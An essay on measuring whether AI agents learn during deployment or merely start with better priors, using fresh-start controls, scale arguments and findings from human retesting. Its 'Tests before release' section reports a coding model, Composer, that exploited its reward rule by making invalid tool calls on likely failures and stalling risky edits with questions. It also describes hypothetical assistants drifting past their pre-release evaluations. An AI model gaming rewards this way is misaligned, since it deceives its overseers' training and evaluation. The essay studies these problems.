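# Telling Learning During Deployment Apart from Better Starting Ability in AI Agents

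## Starting ability, learning and the comparison that separates them

Within-deployment learning is improvement that comes from what an AI agent experiences after someone puts it to work. The starting prior is all the knowledge, habits and search strategies the agent has before its first task in a deployment. When a new agent beats its predecessor over a long series of tasks, it may have started better or improved more along the way, and the final score can look the same in both cases. In *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), a report by the research group Epoch AI, newer models outscored older ones over repeated plays of an obscure board game, but only because they scored higher from the start.

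The two cases call for different forecasts. An agent with a better starting prior is better for every user on its first day. An agent that learns well may look ordinary on the first day and pull ahead over the following weeks, and its copies in different workplaces may end up with different abilities.

### What an agent is and what it can carry forward

Today's agents are built around a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It can take into account only a limited stretch of text at once, called its context window. *Phronix* (2026), a paper on how agents learn, calls such a model "stateless and stochastic". "Stateless" means that the model keeps nothing between calls except what the caller puts back into the prompt, and "stochastic" means that it samples its answer afresh each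 time, so the same question can get different answers.

A model becomes an agent when it runs inside a program called a harness, or scaffold. The model proposes a step, such as reading a file or running a test. The harness carries out the step, adds the result to the context window and calls the model again. The model can only output text, so it acts on the outside world through tools that the harness provides. A test of an agent therefore measures the harness and the model together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, and a better harness can raise the score of an unchanged model. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, writes $\theta_t$ for the weights and $\Sigma_t$ for the scaffold at time $t$. Either can change while the agent is in service.

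An AI agent's weights usually do not change during deployment. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the normal order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Developers update their models in separate batches, and the copy serving users does not train while in use.

An AI agent can still learn when its weights are frozen. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, classifies systems by what changes. The baseline is a frozen system, which gives the same distribution of outputs for a given input no matter who asks or when. Above it are three levels of continual learning, CL1 to CL3.

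At CL1 the carrier is the context window, where information accumulates over the turns of one session and affects later answers. The information disappears when the session ends. A programmer who corrects a coding agent in the morning may see the benefit in the afternoon, but only if the session is still open.

CL2 adds an external store that the system can write to and consult in later sessions, while its weights stay the same. Chatbot memories and notes files that an agent edits for itself work this way. What the agent stores has no effect until it gets back into the context window, so an agent can have the right lesson on disk and still repeat the mistake. *Memorix* (2026), a paper on managing agents' memory, describes several ways for stored text to get back into the context window. The software that runs the agent inserts some rule files in full before work begins. A rule file in a subdirectory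 takes effect only when the agent opens something there. Ordinary files enter when the agent reads them, and some systems search a store for fragments that resemble the current task.

CL3 covers changes to the system's own parameters in response to experience, most obviously its weights. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe something close to it at Cursor, which makes a code editor. Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer, on signals from users' reactions, tests the result, and can release a new version as often as every five hours. In a comparison run on live users, the proportion of the agent's edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Whether this counts as CL3 is debatable. Pacchiardi and colleagues leave new releases by a provider out of their main subject, and Composer's weights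 change between versions, not in the middle of a conversation. But the distinction between a new release and learning during deployment is less clear when versions come every few hours.

One system can combine all of these. It can also carry a great deal forward without performing any better. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which introduces a test of learning across successive assignments, criticizes benchmarks that quiz an agent on its old conversations, because a correct answer shows that the agent can retrieve what it saw but not that it does the next job any better. Testing for that improvement requires comparing the agent with itself.

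### The fresh-start comparison

Call whatever passes from earlier tasks to later ones the carried state: conversation context, notes, stored files or changed weights. The start level is the agent's expected score on a task when it has no experience of the deployment. To measure it, an experimenter gives the same agent the same task with its carried state removed, which is the fresh-start control. The gain from experience on task $t$ is then

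$D(t) = E[\text{score on task } t \text{ with carried state}] - E[\text{score on task } t \text{ from a fresh start}]$

The $E$ stands for an expected value, the average over many attempts. We average because a single attempt can go well or badly by luck.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference as its main measure of learning. The researchers run a system through a sequence of related problems with its history intact, run it again on the same problems without any history, and subtract the second result from the first. Whatever makes a problem easy or hard for that system affects both runs, so the subtraction removes it.

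The comparison depends on resetting the agent to its state on the first day. For an agent that learns in context, a new session is enough. An agent with an external store also needs the store restored to its first-day contents, and one whose weights have changed needs the original weights. Clearing the conversation is not enough if last week's helper script is still in the workspace, where the agent will find and use it. Whether a file should be removed depends on its origin, not its type. A page of instructions that a developer wrote before the deployment is part of the starting prior, but if the agent wrote the same page on its third day from things it had found out, the page is carried state and must be removed.

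An agent given a fresh start can still learn within a task. In a six-hour task, it may discover something in the first hour that helps in the fifth, and that benefit appears in both scores. $D(t)$ measures only the effect of earlier tasks.

Suppose an old model and a new one each work through the same set of tasks twice, once keeping experience from task to task and once starting fresh on every task. Each run is scored out of 100.

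| | From a fresh start | With experience | Gain from experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 45 | 50 | 5 |
| New model | 62 | 70 | 8 |
| Difference | 17 | 20 | 3 |

Someone who sees only the middle column sees a 20-point improvement. Of this, 17 points are a higher start level and 3 are additional gain from experience. The split follows from the definitions: a score with experience equals the start level plus the gain, so

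change in score = change in start level + change in gain.

The scores of 50 and 70 in the middle column would fit a very different split between start level and learning equally well. If the new model had scored 48 from a fresh start, its gain would be 22, and the 20-point difference would consist of 3 points of start level and 17 of learning.

The 3 points are learning in the sense that they would disappear without the experience, but the ability to learn from experience is itself part of what the new model started with. A model that takes better notes, for example, got that skill from its training. The models also had different amounts of room to improve. The old model gained 5 of the 55 points it had left to gain, or 9%, while the new one gained 8 of 38, or 21%. This fraction is the normalised gain, which Asawa and colleagues use to combine tasks with different scoring scales. By that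 measure the new model is more than twice as good a learner, while the raw gains of 5 and 8 suggest a smaller difference. Which measure is better depends on whether a point near the top of the scale is worth the same as a point lower down, and subtracting the scores does not settle that.

### A rising curve without learning

Without the control, a rising learning curve (the plot of performance against amount of experience) is not enough to show that an agent is learning, even if scores climb from the first task to the thirtieth.

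Suppose an agent has no memory, so it starts every task fresh. It succeeds on 40% of hard tasks, 60% of medium tasks and 80% of easy tasks. If it gets ten hard tasks, then ten medium, then ten easy, its success rate rises on average from 40% to 60% to 80%, but $D(t)$ is zero throughout. Conversely, if the tasks become harder and the fresh-start score falls from 60% to 40%, an agent that stays at 60% has a flat curve but a gain of 20 points by the end.

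Asawa and colleagues accept a rising curve as a reliable sign of learning only where the problems are equally difficult, which they seldom are in practice. Total scores can also mislead, since a strong system can score well without learning anything. Their results include a mild example, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 used the same notepad design. GPT-5.4 had the higher normalised reward, 8.0% to 3.5%, though the difference was within the margins of error. Sonnet had the higher normalised gain, 18.2% to 7.8%, and the margins of error did not overlap. The reward figures would have misled a buyer who wanted the agent that improves most with experience.

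### Tests before release

The distinction matters for safety because developers and government institutes test models for dangerous capabilities before release, and these tests essentially measure the start level. The essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative explains why this has been reasonable. An institute receives a model M, tests it and writes a report, and then the developer releases M. The report describes what users will get because the tested and released models are the same. If the weights keep changing during use, users get M′, then M″, and the report describes a model no longer in use.

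All of this can happen without an attacker. The essay gives two hypothetical examples: a coding assistant that gets steadily better at exploiting software flaws by talking with security researchers who all have legitimate purposes, and one that refuses less and less because the users who object to its refusals mostly turn out to have good reasons. Cursor's Composer is a milder but real example. Training at first discarded any attempt that contained an invalid tool call, so the model was not penalized for these calls and learned to make them on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Jackson and colleagues report that they caught this through monitoring and changed the reward.

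The Oxford essay restricts its argument to changed weights. It sets memory aside on the ground that people can delete a harmful document, whereas nobody knows how to cut a harmful pattern out of a network reliably. Pacchiardi and colleagues extend the argument to all three levels, and for the question of what a test measures they seem right to. A test with an empty store doesn't directly measure an agent that has six months of notes, however easy the notes are to delete. (Fazl Barez wrote the essay and is also among the paper's authors, so their agreement on the general point is not independent support.)

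However, a test of an agent's starting level remains a decent guide to the agent in use if gains from experience are small, and there is evidence that they are. Even according to the Oxford essay, continual learning at scale had not arrived for frontier models by January 2026 and was still some way off. In *Continual Learning Bench*, the best system achieved only 25.4% of the possible improvement over its starting level, on tasks designed so that experience would help.

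That evidence is weaker than it looks. The 25.4% is an average over six domains, and one agent in the same study achieved 65.1% of the possible improvement in sales forecasting. The task sequences contained tens of problems, far short of months of work. *Learning on the Job* (2026) also reports a much larger effect. With an external memory of past outcomes and corrections, an agent built on the model Mistral Large succeeded 2.6 times as often as the same kind of agent with a fixed collection of documents, without any change to its weights. (The ratio alone does not give the gain in percentage points, since 10% to 26% and 30% to 78% are both a factor of 2.6.) Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* records gains by October of two to three objectives out of 21 for several frontier models, and five for one model in one setting, on the board game that had shown no learning in July.

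Whether a gain from experience changes a safety decision depends on the starting score as well as the size of the gain. Suppose a developer requires stricter safeguards for any model that scores 65 or higher on some hazardous task. The new model in the table scores 62 from a fresh start, which is below the threshold, but 70 with experience. That 8-point gain is small by most standards, yet it changes the decision. A 20-point gain would not change it for a model that started at 30.

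Tests before release are probably still informative for 2026 models, though less so when the starting level is close to a threshold, and they will probably become less informative if gains keep growing. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose also testing agents after they have gained experience. Evaluators would let a system accumulate experience in a sandbox, suspend its learning at intervals, and run the capability and safety tests on it each time. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that small differences in experience might lead to large differences in behaviour, so evaluators could miss the histories that matter in use.

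## Why one performance curve cannot tell the two apart

When every task in a sequence is equally hard, a rising curve does show learning, but even then its steepness is a poor guide to how well an agent learns. Two agents that learn in exactly the same way can have very different curves because they started with different beliefs.

### How the prior shapes the slope

Suppose an agent has four attempts to find out which of four procedures works at the company where it is deployed. Exactly one works, and the same one works throughout the deployment. The agent tries the procedure it thinks is most likely to work, remembers which ones have failed, and keeps using the one that works once it finds it.

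An agent that gives each of the four procedures a probability of 0.25 succeeds on its first attempt a quarter of the time. It succeeds on its second attempt if either of the first two procedures it picked is the working one, which has a probability of 0.50. The probability rises to 0.75 on the third attempt and 1 on the fourth. A second agent has the same memory and rule, but its beliefs are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. These beliefs are correct on average, meaning that the favourite works in 70% of deployments. The table shows both agents and two variants.

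| Agent | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal beliefs | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Correct favourite (0.7) | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Favourite that never works | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Correct favourite, no memory | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

By the fourth attempt, the agent with equal beliefs has gained 0.75 and the agent with the correct favourite has gained 0.30, although both use the same learning rule. The fresh-start control does not remove this difference, because the fresh-start scores stay at 0.25 and 0.70, so subtracting them gives the same gains. The gains correctly measure what experience added, but they can't be used to rank the agents as learners.

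The agent whose favourite never works has the largest gain in the table, because it has the most to recover from. The agent with no memory learns nothing, yet it has a higher average score than the perfect learner with equal beliefs.

Bayes' rule makes the role of the prior explicit. For each hypothesis $h$ about which procedure works,

$P(h \mid \text{data}) \propto P(\text{data} \mid h)\,P(h)$

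The last term is the prior, and the term before it is the probability of the observed results if $h$ were true. A procedure that works never fails, so one failure sets a procedure's probability to zero, and the agent rescales the others to add up to one. When the favourite fails, the agent's beliefs in the three remaining procedures rise from 0.1 to one third each. An agent that starts with equal beliefs also has one third in each remaining procedure after its first failure, so from then on the two agents have the same chances of success. They differ only in how often their first attempt fails, which is in 75% of deployments for the agent with equal beliefs and 30% for the other.

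Even agents with the same beliefs and the same memory can have different curves if they explore differently. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) points out that some applications allow a period of free exploration in which results do not count, and that agents trained for this take more risks early on. If only the fourth attempt counts, an agent has no reason to start with the procedure it thinks most likely to work. Suppose it leaves the 0.7 procedure until last. Its success rates are then 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0, a gain of 0.9, compared with 0.3 when an agent with the same knowledge tries that procedure first.

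Training produces the agent's learning rule as well as its beliefs. Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent on many tasks so that it adapts quickly to a new one, and Beck and colleagues describe it as two nested loops. In the inner loop, the agent adapts to one task, and the outer loop adjusts the inner loop's parameters so that the adaptation works better over many tasks. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) showed that the trained agent can be understood in Bayesian terms, because it behaves as if it held a probabilistic model of the tasks and updated it on what it saw. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested this on prediction tasks and on bandit tasks, in which an agent chooses repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. The trained agents behaved like ideal Bayesian ones, and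 their internal computations were similar enough for one kind of agent to approximately simulate the other. The weights stay frozen during the task, and *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) explains that the updating happens in the network's activations, the temporary values it computes as it reads its input.

An agent that trained on thousands of deployments like the ones above would ideally end up with both the 0.7 belief and the habit of ruling out failures, and nothing in the training separates the two. It would also do badly in a place where the favourite never works. Beck and colleagues describe this as a general trade-off in meta-learning, where agents adapt quickly to tasks like the training tasks but become less general. An agent's skill at learning may therefore be specific to the kinds of deployment it trained for, so a steep curve in one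 workplace is weak evidence that the agent will learn quickly in another.

### How the scale decides who learned more

Suppose experience raises one agent's success rate from 40% to 60% and another's from 80% to 90%. Which learned more?

| Measure | 40% to 60% | 80% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gain | 20 points | 10 points |
| Normalised gain | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Gain in log-odds | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The weaker agent has the larger raw gain, but the stronger agent has the larger normalised gain, which here is the share of failures that experience eliminated. The stronger agent halved its failures, while the weaker one cut them by a third. The odds of success, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, rose from 0.67 to 1.5 for the weaker agent and from 4 to 9 for the stronger one. Both increased by a factor of 2.25, so the agents have the same gain in log-odds, 0.81 using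 the natural logarithm.

*On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) describes this problem in psychology, using an imagined memory experiment in which recall drops further between 5 and 20 seconds in one condition than in another. The larger drop does not necessarily mean faster forgetting, because the quality of the stored information is not observed directly and has to be inferred from the probability of recall. Loftus drew four possible curves relating recall probability to information quality, all of them rising. For the same data, two of the curves imply that forgetting is faster in the condition where recall dropped more, one implies that it is equally fast in both, and one implies that it is faster in the condition where recall dropped less.

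On a 100 km drive, the same 10 km/h increase in speed saves 30 minutes when going from 40 to 50 km/h but only about 14 when going from 60 to 70 (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011, *On the interpretation of removable interactions*). The size of an AI agent's improvement can likewise depend on how it is measured. In one task in *Continual Learning Bench*, an agent answers questions about an unfamiliar database with a budget of 15 exploratory queries, and its score is the fraction of the budget it leaves unused. If experience takes one agent from 12 queries to 9 and another from 4 to 2, the first agent's score rises more (0.20 versus 0.13), but the second cuts its queries by a larger proportion (a half versus a quarter).

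Some comparisons do not depend on the scale. If one agent starts below another and finishes above it, it gained more on every scale that keeps higher scores higher. For example, an agent that goes from 45% to 75% gains more than one that goes from 62% to 70% on any such scale, because the first interval contains the second. Loftus calls this pattern a crossover and shows that, if we know only that the hidden quantity and the score rise together, comparisons of gains are safe to interpret only when there is a crossover. We can also safely say whether an agent improved or got worse, because rescaling keeps scores in the same order. This applies to success rates on one kind of task, but averages of graded scores can change order when the individual scores are rescaled. The old and new models in the earlier example, which went from 45% to 50% and from 62% to 70%, do not cross. Raw gain, normalised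 gain and log-odds all favour the new model, but another legitimate scale could favour the old one.

Thirty-three years after Loftus's paper, Wagenmakers and colleagues surveyed psychologists, statistics textbooks and journal articles and found that most of the field still did not know about the problem. AI researchers make the same inference when they use two pairs of scores to report that one model "learns more" than another.

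Normalised gain came into AI benchmarks from physics teaching, where some evidence supports its use. Hake (1998), in *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods*, collected test results from before and after 62 introductory mechanics courses with 6,542 students. The 14 courses built around conventional lectures had an average normalised gain of 0.23. The 48 that made students work through problems with immediate feedback averaged 0.48. Across all the courses, raw gain had a correlation of −0.49 with the score before the course, so it tended to make the teaching look worse in classes that already knew some physics. The correlation for normalised gain was only 0.02.

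That is a good reason to prefer normalised gain for comparing physics courses, if we assume that better teachers do not systematically get better-prepared classes. The comparison of teaching methods is less secure, because Hake relied on instructors to send in results and acknowledges that this favoured courses with high gains. For AI agents, a correlation near zero isn't clearly desirable. A model that starts with more knowledge may also be a better learner, and then a fair measure of learning should rise with the starting level.

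Which scale is right depends on how the learning works. In the four-procedure example, normalised gain correctly shows that the two agents learn equally well. After one attempt's worth of experience, the agent with equal beliefs has gained 0.25 of a possible 0.75, and the agent with the correct favourite has gained 0.10 of a possible 0.30. Both normalised gains are one third, whereas the gains in log-odds are 1.10 and 0.54. But the normalised gains match only for some beliefs. With beliefs of 0.7, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.05, the same rule gives a normalised gain of two thirds at that point.

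Now suppose an agent has to choose between two answers, and its success rate equals its confidence in the right one. It then sees evidence that is 2.25 times as likely if the right answer is true as if the wrong one is. By Bayes' rule, this multiplies the odds by 2.25 wherever they start, taking an agent from 40% to 60% or from 80% to 90%. Both agents have made the same use of the same evidence, and their gains are equal when measured in log-odds. For an agent doing real work, nobody knows whether learning is more like eliminating procedures or weighing evidence, and it is probably some of each. A buyer can avoid the question by asking what each extra success is worth. If every success is worth the same amount of money, raw gain is the right measure of the benefit, but it still doesn't measure how much the agent learned.

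Normalised gain is also unreliable near the top of the scale. Suppose an agent's true score is 90 out of 100 with or without experience. If its fresh-start score comes out at 94 by luck, its normalised gain is −67% (−4/6). If the score comes out at 86, the gain is 29% (4/14). These two results average −19%, when the correct value is zero. Asawa and colleagues reduce the problem by averaging the rewards over a whole sequence before they divide. They also use only tasks on which every system starts well below the maximum, because a stronger model and a system that learns are indistinguishable when there is no room to improve.

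### Comparing agents with unequal start levels

Luck in the starting score can look like learning, whatever scale is used. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of solving each of 100 tasks and never learns anything. On a first pass it fails about 40 of them. The experimenter has it write notes on those failures and retry the 40 tasks, and it solves about 24. Its chance on each task was 60% all along, but the notes appear to have rescued 60% of the failures. This is regression to the mean, in which cases selected for an extreme result tend to be less extreme the next time because the first result was partly luck. If the agent had also repeated the 60 tasks it solved, it would have failed about 24 of them. To check whether the notes helped, the experimenter can have the agent retry the same 40 failures without them. If it still solves about 24, the notes made no difference.

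Selecting agents has the same effect as selecting tasks. In *How to Test the Association Between Baseline Performance Level*, a methods article for brain-stimulation researchers, Lega, Cattaneo and Costantini (2022) generated random scores for 50 imaginary people before and after a treatment that did nothing. They then split the group at the median of the first score. The lower half improved and the upper half declined, and both changes were statistically significant.

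They also correlated each person's first score with the change from it, and found a correlation of −0.67. The cause is arithmetic. Write $x$ for the first score and $y$ for the second. The change is $y - x$, so a lucky $x$ raises the first score and lowers the change by the same amount. *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, which deals with recovery from illness, gives an exact formula for the correlation. When both scores have the same spread and their correlation with each other is $\rho$, it reduces to

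$\text{cor}(x,\, y - x) = -\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$

If two scores have equal variance but are unrelated ($\rho = 0$), the correlation between starting score and gain is −0.71. Even a fairly reliable test, with $\rho = 0.8$, gives −0.32 when nobody has really changed. This correlation has misled people in medicine. In many trials of blood-pressure drugs, patients with the highest initial pressure seemed to benefit most. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* reports that this pattern disappeared under a suitable analysis.

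A chart that plots twenty models' gains from memory against their starting levels is open to the same error. It will tend to slope downwards even if memory doesn't help weak models most. Memory may in fact help them most, since strong models have less room to improve, but the slope alone doesn't show this. Oldham's method, one of several corrections statisticians use for human data, correlates the change with the average of the two scores instead of with the first. It assumes that both measurements are equally noisy, but an agent's scores could easily be noisier with experience if its notes sometimes help and sometimes mislead it.

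Agents allow a better method than patients do, because an experimenter can reset them. The experimenter can run the fresh-start control twice, using one set of runs to place each agent on the horizontal axis and subtracting the other set's score from the score with experience. Luck in the two sets is independent, so the built-in negative correlation goes away. Noise in the starting score will still blur a real relationship, but more runs reduce this. Agents that start near the maximum score still have less room to improve, which is a limit of the scale rather than a result of measurement noise.

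Comparing a strong agent with a weak one by matching them on their starting scores leads to Lord's paradox. Frederic Lord, a psychometrician, posed it in 1967 with a hypothetical example about students' weight over a year of college meals. Two statisticians calculated correctly from the same data but reached different conclusions. One found that neither the men nor the women changed weight on average, and concluded that the sexes did not differ in weight gain. The other compared men and women who had started at the same weight, and found that the men gained more.

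Suppose an agent running an old model averages 50 over a large set of tasks, both from a fresh start and with experience. With a new model it averages 70 both times, so neither model gains anything from experience. Scores vary from task to task, and a task's score is typically half as far from its model's average with experience as it was from a fresh start. Tasks on which the old model first scored 60, 10 points above its average, therefore typically fall to 55, while tasks on which the new model first scored 60, 10 points below its average, typically rise to 65. At any given starting score, the new model seems to gain 10 points more than the old one.

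One analysis measures how much each model changed over all the tasks, which is zero for both. The other compares the models on tasks where their starting scores happen to be equal. If the scatter in the scores is luck, any difference between the models on these tasks is regression to the mean and has nothing to do with learning. If the scatter is real, the comparison is accurate for these tasks, but they are unusually hard for the new model and unusually easy for the old one. A regression that controls for the starting score has the same weakness as matching. Simulations in *Dangers of including outcome at baseline as a covariate* produced spurious effects on change in this way, and highly reliable measurements did not necessarily prevent them.

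The fresh-start control on the full set of tasks is enough to answer the overall question, without any matching. Finding out how the models would compare if they had started equal requires a different experiment, in which the experimenter sets the starting level instead of looking for tasks where it happens to match. The experimenter could give the weaker model a briefing that raises its fresh-start score to the stronger model's, then let both learn. This is still imperfect, because the briefing might contain exactly what the weaker model would have learned from experience, and two agents with the same score can have different knowledge.

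### Whether anyone can measure the prior

If unequal priors are the problem, it would help to measure them and take them into account. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, proposed a definition of intelligence that does this. Chollet's complaint was that developers can "buy" any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data, so skill alone is no evidence of intelligence. He defined intelligence instead as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, given its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. In outline, each task contributes the expected value of

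$\frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$

The quantities come from algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Let $H(S)$ be that length for the simplest program $S$ that solves a task well enough, and let $H(S \mid A_0)$ be the length when the program that produces $S$ can also draw on the agent as it was at the start. The agent's prior for the task is then

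$P = \frac{H(S) - H(S \mid A_0)}{H(S)}$

The measure of prior knowledge is 0 if the initial agent is no help and 1 if it already contains the solution. Chollet measures experience on the same scale by counting, at each step, how much the new data could reduce what the system still has to find out. Information that is irrelevant or already absorbed adds nothing.

The four-procedure example has a simple counterpart of this in ordinary information theory. Finding out which of four equally likely procedures works takes 2 bits of information. An agent with beliefs of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 lacks only 1.36 bits on average, so its prior supplies 0.64 bits and experience has to supply the rest. Priors plus experience come to 2 bits for both agents, and both end up with the same skill. Dividing one by the other therefore rates them equal, which is correct and which their learning curves concealed.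 (The example leaves out generalisation difficulty, since the agent faces the same situation every time.)

But the calculation works only because we wrote the beliefs down ourselves. For a real agent, it would require finding the shortest program that turns billions of weights into a solution, and no general method exists for doing that. Chollet says that fully quantifying prior knowledge would be "generally impractical". He recommends comparing only systems with similar priors and seeing which needs less experience to reach a fixed level of skill. Without similar priors, we would mistake a better prior for better learning. In the example, the agent with equal beliefs needs three attempts to reach a success rate of 75%, while the agent with the correct favourite needs two.

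It is also unclear what belongs in the prior. Chollet wants to control for knowledge about the world but not for priors about how to learn, because he considers those priors part of the intelligence the test is meant to measure. He concedes in a footnote that the boundary is subjective, since knowledge makes learning easier. The boundary is very hard to draw for a language-model agent. For example, the habit of reading the error log before trying again reflects knowledge about software, but it is also a strategy for learning from failure. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, raises doubts about whether everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills. That objection matters less here, where the issue is whether that efficiency can be measured at all.

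Chollet's practical answer was a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now called ARC-AGI. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The tasks assume only what developmental psychologists call core knowledge, which covers the persistence of objects, the goals of agents, small numbers and simple geometry. There is no need to measure test-takers' prior knowledge if they all start with the same relevant knowledge.

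This worked less well once developers could train models on huge numbers of similar puzzles. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests, reports giving Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of plain integers in a prompt that mentioned neither ARC nor colours. In its reasoning, the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is the colour code ARC uses. The foundation infers that the model's training had included a lot of ARC data. The trace shows that the model's prior was not the one the test assumes, though a single trace cannot show how much that knowledge raised the score. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) lists methods for separating knowledge from reasoning among the new ideas the field still needs.

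The foundation's newer test consists of small games without instructions. It scores players on how few actions they need, relative to humans, to solve a game they have never seen. To keep the games distinct, the designers checked whether one program could solve two of them while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too similar. This check is a practical approximation of Chollet's measure, but it compares games with each other, not with what a player already knows. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), which recorded people thinking aloud as they played, found that they too used prior knowledge to make sense of the games, and calls for tests that challenge familiar assumptions.

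Priors therefore can't be measured well enough to use in Chollet's formula. For a single agent they don't need to be, because both runs of the fresh-start comparison begin with the same prior. For comparisons between agents, the best available approach is to have them learn facts that no prior could contain. The database task in *Continual Learning Bench* does this with arbitrary conventions. One column is named "vrf", and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. A well-trained agent may still guess that "vrf" stands for "verified", or know to check the units before adding up prices, and it will then learn the rest sooner than an agent that doesn't.

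## Practice effects in human testing

Psychologists have the same problem when they test people. If someone gets the same score on a memory test at 56 and at 62, their memory may be unchanged, or it may have got worse while having seen the test before made up the difference. A practice effect, also called a retest effect, is a rise in a test score caused by having taken the same test or a similar one before. According to *Retaking Employment Tests* (2017), research on these effects goes back nearly 100 years.

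In the terms used for agents, a practice effect is a gain from the experience of taking the test itself. Psychologists usually want to remove it to see whether the person has changed. They first have to estimate it before they can subtract it, and the estimation step is the part that carries over to agents.

### How much people gain

Researchers report practice effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's scores are spread. *Retesting in selection* (Hausknecht, Halpert and colleagues, 2007) pooled 50 studies with 134,436 participants and found an average gain of 0.26 standard deviations on tests of cognitive ability. On an IQ scale, where one standard deviation is 15 points, that is a gain of about 4 points, enough to lift someone from the middle of the distribution to the 60th percentile.

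*Scoring Higher the Second Time Around* (Calamia, Markon and Tranel, 2012) combined nearly 1,600 practice effect sizes from tests that clinical neuropsychologists use. *Retest effects in working memory capacity tests* (Scharfen, Jansen and Holling, 2018) reports that the averages in that study ranged from 0.16 to 0.34, depending on the mental function. The 2018 paper itself found an average of 0.28 for working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while processing it.

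People who retake a test gain more when the questions are the same than when they are new questions of the same kind. Sommer and Arendasy (2025), in *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, give average gains from several meta-analyses of 0.37 to 0.42 on identical forms of a test and 0.22 to 0.23 on alternate forms, which have new questions. Taken at face value, these figures mean that more than half of the gain on an identical form does not come from remembering the questions. But the two sets of figures don't come from one controlled comparison, and alternate forms vary in how much their questions differ from the originals. When the questions differ only on the surface, people often gain almost as much as on an identical form, so some of the average gain on alternate forms may still come from remembering particular solutions.

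Practice gains get smaller with repetition. *Retest effects in cognitive ability tests* (Scharfen, Peters and Holling, 2018) combined 174 samples totalling 153,185 people and found no further gains after the third test, though in the working-memory studies scores kept rising up to the fourth. But *Response Time Reduction Due to Retesting in Mental Speed Tests* (Scharfen, Blum and Holling, 2018) found that people kept getting faster over four tests, with no plateau. Similarly, an agent's success rate could level off while the number of steps it needs keeps falling.

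Once a person's scores plateau, another test adds no further benefit, but the existing benefit can persist. Waiting is the only way to reset a person, and it doesn't work very well. Salthouse and Tucker-Drob (2008), in *Implications of short term retest effects for longitudinal change*, note that practice effects could take as long as 12 years to become undetectable.

The evidence is mixed on who gains most from retesting. Sommer and Arendasy report larger gains for people with higher general ability. In *Quantification of practice effects in a self-administered online cognitive pre-screening test*, participants classed as cognitively impaired started lower and gained more on same-day retests than the others. If the classification depended on the first score, some of that gain is regression to the mean.

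### What the extra points are made of

Lievens, Reeve and Heggestad (2007) proposed three causes of practice effects, and *The Impact of Situational Test Anxiety on Retest Effects* (Jendryczko, Scharfen and Holling, 2019) explains how each would affect the test. First, taking the test may have improved the ability it measures, in which case the test is as valid as before. Second, anxiety or a misunderstood rule may have lowered the first score, in which case the second is more accurate. Third, the person may have learned skills that help only on this test, such as ruling out wrong answers to a multiple-choice question instead of solving it, which would make the second score a worse measure of ability.

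Jendryczko and colleagues tested the role of anxiety by giving people a test of figure patterns seven times. Scores rose most between the first two sessions, when interference from anxiety also fell substantially. Scores kept rising until the fourth session, even though there was no sign of interference after the second. The fall in interference may therefore explain part of the first gain, but something else must explain the later ones.

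Higher scores on a retest are unlikely to reflect a real rise in general ability. Sommer and Arendasy report that gains from retesting do not seem to extend to broader abilities, and favour the explanation that people gradually learn which solution strategies suit the test. *Practice-Oriented Retest Learning as the Basic Form of Cognitive Plasticity* (Yang, 2011) describes a large study in which adults practised reasoning, memory and attention tasks online for six weeks. They improved at those tasks but not at others that measured the same abilities. Yang also cites training studies with wider benefits, mostly for skills such as switching between tasks.

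If most of the gain is narrow skill, a second score should be worse at predicting how people will do elsewhere, but the evidence on this is mixed. *Retaking Employment Tests* found that retest scores are more reliable than first scores and somewhat more strongly related to academic and job performance. But in *Retest Effects in Operational Selection Settings*, people who passed on their first attempt later did better academically than people who reached the same score on their second. Both findings can be right, because second scores may accurately rank people who have all taken the test twice and still be too high to compare with other people's first scores.

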